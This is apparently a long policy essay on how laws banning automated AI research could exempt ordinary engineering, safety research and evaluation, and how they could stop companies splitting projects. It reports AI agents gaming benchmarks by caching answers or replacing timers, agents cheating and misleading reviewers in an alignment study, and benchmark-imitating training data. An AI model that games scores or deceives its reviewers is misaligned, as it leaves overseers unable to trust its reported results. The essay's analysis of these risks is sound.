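In *JustGoal* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent a goal, a few short instructions and access to the chips. The agent wrote its own tests. Its kernels were faster than libraries maintained by human experts on 8 of 10 operations, with speedups of 1.14 to 2.34 times. It did worst on one part of FlashAttention-4, a heavily tuned attention kernel, where it reached 0.77 times the library's speed. This was autonomous research by almost any measure, and because the agent was general-purpose, a legislator couldn't prevent such work by restricting specialized kernel software.

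### False speed-ups

Agents also find ways to score well without writing a faster kernel. Some agents that Lin and colleagues tested saved the answer during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during the timed run. Others hid work from the timer or replaced the timing function. The benchmark's checks flagged 14.5 percent of submissions for such tricks. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), saved answers produced apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times.

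An older benchmark, KernelBench, had a similar problem. One of its tasks is to replace negative numbers with zero and leave the rest unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so a kernel written by GPT-5.5 could return its input unchanged and pass, with an apparent speed-up of 374 times. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added hidden tests with other inputs, including negative ones, and turned on a standard setting that makes the comparison software faster. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were on average slower than the software they were supposed to beat.

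Those models wrote each kernel without being able to run and revise it, so the study doesn't refute the later results from agents. The Amazon figures are also more reliable than most, because NVIDIA's site checked and timed the kernels itself. But on one group of problems, changing only the comparison setting moved GPT-5.5's result from 1.67 to 0.88. A law with a threshold for efficiency gains would have to specify such settings, or a company could choose the ones that made its gains look smallest.

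### The same loop in other software

Compilers are used for games and weather models as well as AI. Slides from LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describe a rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for when a compiler should copy a short function into the place that calls it. After a day and a half, the rule was 5.23 percent better at reducing program size than one that people had developed. NVIDIA sells chips for many purposes, and its CompileIQ software searches for the best compiler settings for each program. NVIDIA notes that many applications besides AI spend most of their time in a small part of their code.

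AlphaEvolve improved the scheduler that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system cut unnecessary data writes in a Google database by 20 percent. A change like that could speed up a bank's record-keeping or a pipeline that prepares training data.

Bug fixes can matter more to AI progress than kernel optimizations. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two or three days. The fix probably helped the company's research more that week than a slightly faster kernel would have, but few legislators would want to criminalize it.

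Some projects use AI chips or AI research methods for other purposes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without unscrambling it. The code runs on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Somov (2026), in *Auto-Optim*, describes how an agent at the video company HeyGen made part of a video-generating model three times as fast. HeyGen adapted the method from a loop for training models, and says others can reuse it by swapping three files. (The article's subtitle says there was no human in the loop, but when the agent got stuck, the staff added a rule telling it to stop making tiny adjustments.)

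### Four ways to write the exemption

A drafter could exempt ordinary software engineering in at least four ways:

- by type of code, exempting software that isn't specific to neural networks
- by deployment, exempting software that no frontier developer uses to train models
- by size of gain, exempting changes that cut the cost of a training run by less than 5 percent
- by closed loop, exempting software that doesn't help to build the AI system that wrote it or that system's successor

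The table applies them to five of the projects. It assumes that Google's scheduler also manages the computers that train Gemini, and that the jobs that crashed at Anthropic were part of work on future Claude models.

| Project | Type of code | Deployment | Size of gain | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel | Disputed | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Google's scheduler | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
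| Fix for Anthropic's crashing jobs | Exempt | Covered | Covered if the crashes wasted at least 5 percent | Covered |
| HeyGen's video model | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Encryption on TPUs | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

An exemption based on the type of code would misclassify the most important case, or at least leave it open to legal dispute. Weather models also use matrix multiplication, so a developer could call its most valuable kernels general-purpose. Exempting all kernels would avoid that dispute, but it would also exempt the new methods that kernels sometimes contain. Successive versions of FlashAttention, for example, substantially changed the algorithm as well as the code. A kernel can also use less precise numbers or compute an approximation, which may change how well the model learns.

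Exempting software based on where it is deployed would allow anything that people develop outside frontier companies. Amazon's team plans to release its kernels, and a frontier developer could download them. Google has made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which would be legal if Klarna doesn't count as a frontier developer. The exemption might also cover a kernel that a frontier company uses only to answer customers. But a model also has to produce answers during reinforcement learning, so the company would have a strong incentive to use the kernel there too.

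A law that limits the size of a gain must specify what the percentage measures. AlphaEvolve's improvement was well above 5 percent for the kernel but well below it for the training run. If the limit applies to the run, the same code can be legal at one company and illegal at another, because the kernel may take up a different share of each company's training time. Making a kernel 1.3 times as fast shortens a run by 9 percent if the kernel took up 40 percent of the time, but by only about 1 percent if it took up 5 percent.

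As with the output clause, a long series of small improvements would stay legal unless the law used a cumulative threshold. In one of Amazon's searches, the kernel went from 6.25 to 27.36 times as fast as the baseline in 270 steps, an average gain of about half a percent per step. It stayed at the same speed or got slower in 76 of those steps.

The closed-loop exemption addresses the worry about recursive self-improvement most directly. AlphaEvolve's kernel work would still be covered, because Google used the results to train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. But Amazon's team used Anthropic's model, so that loop stays open unless Anthropic adopts the kernels. Inside a frontier company the exemption would exempt very little, since almost any compiler or scheduler that the company's agents improve will eventually help to train their successors. The law would also have to define "closed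 loop", because Somov uses the term differently, for a process that makes a change, measures it and then keeps or reverts it.

### How large a gap?

Anthropic's account of AI progress supports covering this work. According to Anthropic, major new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that's right, a ban that exempts kernels, data pipelines and bug fixes leaves out much of what improves the next model. It also leaves out the work that agents can do with the least help. A government could pass such a ban to slow AI down and see little change.

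The argument for an exemption is that other industries also use these methods. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve reduced errors in DNA analysis by 30 percent and made a logistics company's routes 10.4 percent more efficient. A ban that covered the optimization loop itself would stop this work or require a license for it. A ban limited to frontier companies would be narrower, but Google would still need permission to let an agent improve the scheduler behind its other services.

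The gap is probably smaller than the headline speed-ups suggest, at least for kernels. On the benchmark's two largest groups of problems, physical limits would hold a perfect kernel to about 10 times the baseline speed, and Amazon's kernels already reach about 4 times. New chips allow some further speed-ups, but a kernel on a given chip can't keep getting faster. Improvements in training methods have no comparable known limit. The best-documented saving in a frontier training run is still Google's 1 percent from 2025, though developers may have found larger ones since and kept them secret.

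A drafter could therefore exempt changes that leave the model's calculations alone:

> *Same-output clause (illustration).* The prohibition does not apply to a software change that leaves the results of a model's calculations the same, within a tolerance set by the regulator.

This clause would protect the faster kernel, the compiler and the scheduler, but not a new training method or an approximation that exceeds the tolerance. An inspector could check compliance by running the old and new code on inputs the developer hasn't seen, as Zhang and colleagues did. The clause would still let a developer get 10 percent more training from the same chips, so it would work best alongside a cap on arithmetic operations.

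It would be less reliable for bug fixes. If a data loader has been skipping a tenth of the training text, fixing it changes everything the model computes afterwards, so the fix would need its own exemption.

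## Safety research and evaluation work

An exemption for code that leaves a model's results unchanged does not cover safety research, which aims to change what a model does. Safety researchers would need a separate exemption, as vaccine makers and security testers did. But safety research at an AI company uses much the same agents, chips and training methods as capabilities research, and some of it has made models considerably more useful. An exemption broad enough to protect safety research could also allow most of what the ban is meant to stop.

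### Training from human feedback

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published a method for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody knows how to write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one in each pair. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to get high scores from that model. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip. The researchers presented this as safety work because a system that pursues a badly specified goal can cause harm.

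OpenAI later used the method on language models. In the company's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it built with a similar method.

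Christiano argued in 2023 that the work hadn't sped up AI much, partly because other developers would probably have done it anyway. He may be right, but a purpose test would have been hard to apply to the work at any stage. A foreseeable-effect test might have allowed the 2017 paper, which was about simulated robots and video games, and prohibited the 2022 one.

### Safety scores that track capability

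In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability benchmarks across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the capability results.

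Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation ranges from −100 percent for reversed rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They counted anything below 40 percent as low.

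| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests with a machine-written suffix | −28.4% |
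| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They say it can happen when people treat a safety team's papers as safety research by default, when companies want to look responsible, or when researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. An exemption from a criminal law would be a stronger motive than any of these.

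The name of a research topic also turned out to be a poor guide to the work it covers. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Language models' scores on one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while their scores on another measure correlated at only 20.1 percent. A statute that exempted "calibration research" would therefore cover two quite different activities.

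These figures compare different models, most of them long out of date. They show that more capable models score higher on a benchmark, but not that a project to raise the score makes a given model more capable. To find that out, researchers have to train the same model in different ways and compare the results.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this in August with AI agents as the researchers. The project, from Anthropic and its fellows program, is close to the sixth test activity, the search for a less deceptive model. It covered ten failures:

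- deception
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring rule
- concealed uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. All five could see one another's scores and code.

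Each method was scored by how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score it closed. If a model starts at 40 out of 100 and rises to 85, the method has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 percent. The evaluator took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so failing to improve on just one benchmark made a method's overall score zero.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not been told about and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

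Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent, but the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

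Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The result is still good evidence that agents can search for fixes quickly when a computer can score the answer. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. TechCrunch covered the work under the headline *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026), and a prosecutor might also describe it as self-improving AI. Without an exemption, many of the proposed bans would cover this experiment because an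 AI system helped train a stronger one.

### Would the same agents do capabilities work?

Little in the process is specific to safety. The agents could run the same loop of proposing, training and scoring on programming benchmarks instead of deception benchmarks, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. Many of the methods the agents chose are general, such as training a model on its own better answers. Chen and colleagues expect capability research to have easier access to feedback. Anthropic has released the software for anyone to use.

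The capability gains might be smaller than the safety gains. Half an hour of training may be enough to stop a small model from flattering users but not to teach it much programming. The study also forbade the agents to copy a stronger model's answers, one of the quicker ways to improve a weak model. So the results show that the same software could be used to attempt capabilities research, but not how well the agents would do at it.

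Research on a safety topic can also advance capabilities, as with the project on weak models supervising stronger ones in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the performance usually lost to weak supervision, while human researchers recovered 23 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000. Safety researchers want such methods because people may soon have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A developer could also use these methods to train a model in subjects where no expert can supply the right answers, which would be capabilities research.

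In the August study, the evaluator rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. It had no rule against raising those scores, and it didn't test programming. This approach made sense for Anthropic, which wanted safer models that were still useful. An inspector enforcing a ban would instead need to check whether a method for reducing deception had also made the model better at programming.

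### Tests that can become training

Testers can only find out whether a model can do AI research by having it do some. For example, when Anthropic asks a new model to speed up training code, a successful test produces faster training code. Governments can't simply forbid such tests, because a law with a capability threshold depends on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also provides for evaluations of the medium-sized models it permits, so that its technical body can notice progress in AI methods and adjust the limits on training.

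A good automated test consists of tasks, an environment in which to attempt them and a program that scores each attempt. Reinforcement learning needs the same three parts. A company that has built a test of whether a model can break into a network can therefore use that test to train a model to do so.

Training a model on a hacking test may also raise its general ability. Ren and colleagues examined tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that models that knew more were generally more capable, with correlations of 81 to 88 percent. This doesn't prove that training on such a test raises general ability, but it gives a regulator reason to check.

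Keeping benchmark questions secret helps only partly. The agents in the August study never saw the questions, but they knew which benchmarks the evaluator used and received the scores, which was enough for them to keep improving. If a regulator lets a company submit a model 150 times, the company can optimize for the scores. The regulator could limit the number of scored attempts, or keep one test in reserve as Chen and colleagues did.

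The fifth test activity, building a test for a dangerous capability, has several stages that a carve-out might treat differently. A carve-out could easily exempt writing the test and running existing models on it to check that the tasks are neither trivial nor impossible, because neither step changes a model.

Testers may want to know the most a model could do in the hands of a determined attacker. If the model refuses to attempt the test tasks, they may train it to cooperate or train it on similar tasks. This produces a more dangerous model, at least temporarily. An exemption could allow this training if the testers keep the altered copy isolated and delete it afterwards.

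The prohibition should apply to the last stage, reusing the test as training material. An inspector could compare the test files with the company's training data, but an agent can quickly rewrite the tasks so that no file matches. Chen and colleagues found ten attempts to build training data that imitated a benchmark. In one, the agent planned to describe its copied material as "genuinely generic".

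### The case against an exemption, and the case for a broad one

The main argument against any exemption is that companies would relabel their capabilities research as safety work, some of them in good faith. In *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so it could lose most of its chance to contribute if it botched a pretraining run. If a legislature based an exemption on that reasoning, the pretraining run would count as safety work.

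Agents would make relabelling easier. The August study produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper explaining the motivation, and an inspector couldn't read many of them closely. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 cases, and in eight of them the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about its proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection.

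Exempt research could also reach wrong conclusions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent sabotages it. Much of the work requires judgment that is hard to supervise, so its conclusions could be convincing but wrong. A government might then lift its ban because of a false assurance of safety. Chen and colleagues accept the concern, but consider their own project comparatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks, rather than open-ended judgment, to test whether a fix works.

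Supporters of a broad exemption can point out that a ban on new research leaves existing models in use, with their faults. Users will keep finding new ways to make them misbehave. If developers can't use agents to find fixes, dangerous behavior may continue longer than necessary. Amodei adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

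A halt is also more valuable if people do safety research during it. MIRI's agreement would stop work on superintelligence until people can build it safely, which presumably requires a lot of that research and could take decades. The agreement's article on research doesn't mention safety research. Safety projects that don't materially advance toward superintelligence would still be legal, but the useful ones might be hard to distinguish from restricted research. The agreement would allow auditors inside such hard-to-distinguish projects.

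The case for a broad safety exemption is weaker if a ban covers only automated research, rather than all AI research, because people could still do safety research themselves with AI systems assisting. They would be slower on problems where results can be scored clearly. One of the August agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants earned $150 an hour. The loss would probably be smaller on vaguer problems, where agents have poor judgment and their errors are hard to detect. The case for exempting evaluation is stronger, since a government needs it to know which models are dangerous and to enforce its own rules.

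### Five forms of carve-out

The table applies five possible exemptions to the two test activities.

| Basis of the exemption | Test for a dangerous capability | Search for a less deceptive model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Exempt | Exempt | The developer writes the aim |
| List of permitted topics | Exempt if listed | Exempt if listed | Misses new dangers, and a topic doesn't determine the effect |
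| Licensed institution | Exempt at a licensed evaluator | Exempt at a licensed laboratory | Needs models that the companies hold |
| Advance approval | Exempt once approved | Exempt once approved | Reviewers can't assess hundreds of methods |
| Limits on use of results | Exempt, but nobody may train on the test | Exempt, but the method can't go into a more capable model | May block a fix where it is needed most |

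A stated aim may be enough for a company restraining itself, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait, but a prosecutor would have to prove it.

A list of topics is more predictable, but it would omit failures that nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues warn that some may appear only in more capable models. A regulator could instead list benchmarks, admitting only those whose scores have a low correlation with capability. It would have to recalculate the correlations for each generation of models, because some tests that once measured something separate from capability no longer do.

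Licensing public laboratories and nonprofit evaluators reduces the motive to relabel prohibited research as safety work, because these institutions have no product to improve. Such a laboratory could have done the main part of the August study, which used open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, but it would have needed access to an unreleased model to repeat the work on the early Opus 4.8. Licensing Anthropic's own safety team would bring back the motive, because the team's results are useful to its colleagues.

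A regulator could adapt the August study's procedure for advance approval. Each agent had to describe its method before training. Monitoring models compared the description with the code, and approval applied only to that exact version. A human reviewer could approve the whole project, including the models, benchmarks and chip time, and leave individual methods to automatic checks. But the reviewers in the study were themselves copies of Claude, so a regulator would want its own reviewers.

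A limit on using the results is the only one of the five that addresses what happens after the research succeeds. If it is absolute, it defeats the purpose, since developers want a method for reducing deception so they can use it in their next model. A workable version would permit the use if the method doesn't also make the model more capable:

> *Safety clause (illustration).* The prohibition does not apply to a project that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, or looks for ways to reduce it, if (a) the developer has registered the models, measures and chip time in advance; (b) nobody trains a model outside the project on the project's tests; and (c) the developer uses a resulting method in another model only after an independent evaluator has found that the method does not raise that model's programming and AI research scores by more than a set margin.

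The clause lets the agents build their hacking test but forbids using it to train the next product. It also lets them search for a less deceptive model. If their best method makes the model check its claims, which also improves its programming, they may finish the project, but condition (c) keeps the method out of other models, so some safety would be lost. The evaluator would also need to train two versions of the other model, one with the method and one without. This takes little compute if the method applies to a brief final stage of training, but a great deal if it changes pretraining.

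Training from human feedback might have passed this test. Early versions of InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, even though people much preferred their answers. An evaluator who looked only at benchmark scores could have approved the method that led to ChatGPT. To catch such a case, the evaluator would also have to measure how much useful work people get out of the model, which takes longer and is easier to dispute.

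## Splitting the work and using general-purpose agents

The safety clause applies to one registered project at a time, and most of the other specimen clauses also depend on where one piece of work ends and the next begins. The company doing the work usually decides that. If it splits a forbidden project into small enough parts, each part may be lawful, as the 4 percent gains are under the output clause. It can spread the parts across tasks, teams, companies or countries. AI agents make this easier because they can divide a large job among themselves and combine the results.

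A company can also use a general-purpose agent for prohibited research. A primary-function test would miss it, and a low capability threshold would ban it for everyone. Lawmakers and courts have tried to solve problems like these two in banking, tax, export and copyright law.

### Deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions, which means arranging them to avoid the report, typically by splitting one large deposit into several small ones. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, restates the definition. It covers transactions of any size, at one bank or several, on one day or many, by a person acting alone or with others, if the person meant to evade the report.

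In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment that large, but not a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, which means splitting a cash transaction to avoid a reporting requirement. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the criminal penalties applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Prosecutors had to prove both that Ratzlaf meant to avoid the report and that he knew structuring was illegal. The majority pointed out that people split deposits for many reasons. A business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to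 reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that news of a large deposit would attract burglars.

According to the Justice Department's *Structuring*, prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the willfulness requirement that September, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

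Investigators often inferred that purpose from the deposits alone. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the inspectorate that audits the US tax service, covers 278 structuring investigations in which TIGTA could determine where the money came from. In 91 percent of them the source was legal, often a business such as a restaurant, gas station or jewelry store. Agents generally seized the money before asking the owners about it. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and in most of these TIGTA found no evidence that anybody had checked them. The tax service narrowed its policy in 2014. In 2019 Congress limited seizures in structuring cases to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime, as Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* reports.

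A pattern of small tasks would be even weaker evidence against an AI company, because engineering managers routinely divide large projects this way, while few people have a good reason to buy checks at several banks in one evening.

A bank must also file the report, whatever the customer's motive, if it knows that several transactions by or for the same person add up to more than $10,000 in a day. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) applies this rule to a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money-transfer company. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both and so had to report them.

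Companies with a common owner are a harder case. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent. A bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's bills.

### Treating several steps as one

American tax law has a broader remedy, the step-transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes a court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax effects. A court can ignore the stops and tax the direct route. Under the end-result test, judges ask whether the taxpayer intended the steps from the outset as parts of a single transaction. Under the interdependence test, they ask whether the steps would have made sense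 without one another. A third test, which courts seldom use, requires a binding commitment to the later steps.

The choice of test would matter a great deal for AI research. In the U.S. Tax Court case *William R. Klauer v. Commissioner*, the government argued that sales of three parcels of land were interdependent. The court disagreed because the buyer could have exercised any of its three options separately, depending on how much money Congress provided. A company whose agents found twelve small efficiency gains could similarly argue that the gains were independent because each is useful alone. Under the end-result test, the twelve would count as one project if the company had planned them together.

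That test needs a starting date, which litigants can dispute. In the Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the taxpayer said the series began in 2006 and 2007, when the parties made the original agreements. The government said it began in 2011, when they renewed one agreement and used it. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had focused on the final payment instead of the intent at the start. Research plans change more often than financial contracts, so a company could claim that it thought of the seventh task only after finishing the sixth.

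Courts can also judge a plan as a whole under a related rule, which denies tax benefits to transactions without economic substance. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a four-step restructuring by the telecommunications company Liberty Global. According to Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*, the company argued that its first three steps were basic business transactions. The majority answered that ordinary steps didn't exempt the plan they belonged to. In August the court refused to rehear the case, over three dissents. The majority's test was whether a taxpayer sought a benefit Congress hadn't intended. In *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), Judge Allison Eid objected that this test relied too much on courts and the government to make the law clear.

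Her objection would be stronger in a criminal case. Liberty Global lost a tax refund, whereas a research manager could lose her freedom.

### One project in twelve parts

Suppose a law requires a license before AI systems carry out any project that can reasonably be expected to cut training costs by 10 percent or more. A drafter could combine the banking and tax rules to stop companies from dividing such a project:

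> *Aggregation clause (illustration).* (a) Tasks count as one project if they follow a common plan to combine their results, no matter who does them, where or when. (b) A developer must obtain a license for the project if it knows of enough of the tasks to reach the threshold, or would know from the records this law requires. (c) The regulator shall presume that separately owned companies have no common plan, unless joint direction, shared staff, shared code or similar evidence shows otherwise. (d) No person may divide a project to avoid a license.

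Suppose a frontier developer plans twelve tasks, gives six to its own agents and hires a contractor whose agents do the other six. Each task should cut training costs by 1 percent, and the savings don't overlap. Six tasks leave 0.99^6 ≈ 0.941 of the original cost, a saving of about 6 percent, so neither firm's share needs a license. All twelve leave 0.99^12 ≈ 0.886, a saving of about 11 percent, so the project as a whole needs one.

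Small changes in the facts affect who needs the license:

| Facts | Developer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's research director knows the whole plan; the contractor knows only its own six tasks | Needs a license | Doesn't |
| The director shows the contractor the whole plan | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| The developer's agents made the plan, and no person read it | Needs a license, because its logs contain the plan | Doesn't |
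| The firms work independently, publish their results and later use each other's | Doesn't | Doesn't |

The director also violates part (d) if she divided the work to stay under the threshold. A message telling colleagues to keep each firm below 10 percent would be good evidence of that purpose. A manager who hired the contractor because her own staff were busy has not violated part (d), although her company still needs the license. If Congress added the word "willfully", prosecutors would probably have to prove that the director knew the division itself was illegal, as in *Ratzlaf*.

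The contractor has a reason not to ask what the other six tasks are. American courts limit this tactic by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A contractor that just never asked might escape liability under that standard. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* favors strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove what the contractor knew, but the rule would also punish a contractor that had no way to find out about the other tasks.

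The clause would catch some collaborators who aren't trying to evade the law. Chip makers often help their largest customers tune software, and their engineers may work in the customer's code for months. If a chip maker and a frontier developer plan a year of such work with agents and expect to save more than 10 percent in total, both would need a license. A university group that joins the plan and sees all of it would need one too. Most of these collaborators would face only an application and a delay, as long as criminal penalties are limited to part (d).

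Publication is harder to deal with because two companies could secretly agree on a plan and exchange the results through public code libraries. The clause rightly exempts firms that publish their results independently, so an inspector would need evidence of the agreement. If the law instead treated every use of published code as a common plan, it would cover most open-source software projects.

### The records behind the clause

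A bank can add up deposits because each one has an amount, a date and a customer's name. Research tasks have no common unit, so the law would have to require records that make them comparable. For each substantial task, a developer would need to keep:

- the larger task or plan it came from, and who or what assigned it
- the AI system that did the work and the chip time it used
- a forecast of the effect on training costs, written before the work began
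- the models and companies that received the result

The forecast matters because the license threshold depends on what people could reasonably expect. A company could enter a low forecast every time, so an inspector would compare old forecasts with results. If a dozen tasks all saved five times as much as predicted, the company would need to explain why.

The law should also make a company responsible for what its own records contain. One model is the casino rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, which treats a casino as knowing about multiple transactions if any employee knows about them through work, including from examining the casino's books and logs. An AI rule would have to go further and treat a company as knowing what is in an agent's log even if no employee has read it.

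Neither firm in the example will want to show the other its research logs. The firms could use a shared project number and let the regulator, or an auditor bound to secrecy, match the records. Work abroad is harder to check because the regulator may have no power to inspect a foreign contractor. The developer's license could require it to hire only contractors that agree to inspection.

A regulator that demanded a report for every task would get far more reports than it could read. In October 2025 FinCEN and the American banking regulators told banks that transactions near $10,000 aren't, by themselves, enough to require a suspicious-activity report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* quotes a Treasury official as saying that banks had spent substantial time and money on inefficient, unnecessary reporting of structuring data on legitimate businesses. An AI regulator could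 ask companies to keep the task records and report only when a planned total approaches the threshold.

### Tools that nobody built for AI research

The aggregation clause covers the use of any AI system, so a company cannot avoid it by using a general-purpose agent. A law that regulates the agents themselves needs another way to distinguish agents built for prohibited research from general-purpose ones. Export law has long used the phrase "specially designed" to make this kind of distinction, and the United States adopted a detailed definition of the phrase in October 2013.

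The definition first covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance or function, along with parts, accessories and software for use with a controlled item. It then excludes certain parts and software, including ordinary screws and wire, as well as software developed for general use with no particular product in mind. An exporter claiming the general-use exclusion needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

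This gives exporters a fairly predictable test, and the Commerce Department has offered an online tool that takes them through it question by question. But the answer can depend on paperwork. If two companies make the same general-purpose component and only one kept its design files, only that company can use the release.

Applied to AI, the definition would probably cover a program built to run pretraining experiments but not a general coding agent. A customer could then give the general agent a page of instructions and have it do similar work. The regulator could call the instructions specially designed, but anybody can write a new set. The phrase would therefore help control the sale of specialized research software but do very little to stop research with general agents.

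Export law fills a similar gap with controls on end use. An American exporter may need a license for an otherwise uncontrolled product if it knows the buyer will use the product to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI law could likewise restrict what people knowingly do with general-purpose agents without restricting the agents themselves.

Legislators might also want to hold suppliers responsible. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programs. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Sony wasn't liable for selling it, because it was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court considered file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. It held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a tool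 with the object of promoting infringement. The evidence included the defendants' efforts to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for illegal copying. Grokster shut down that November, but people went on sharing files illegally with other software.

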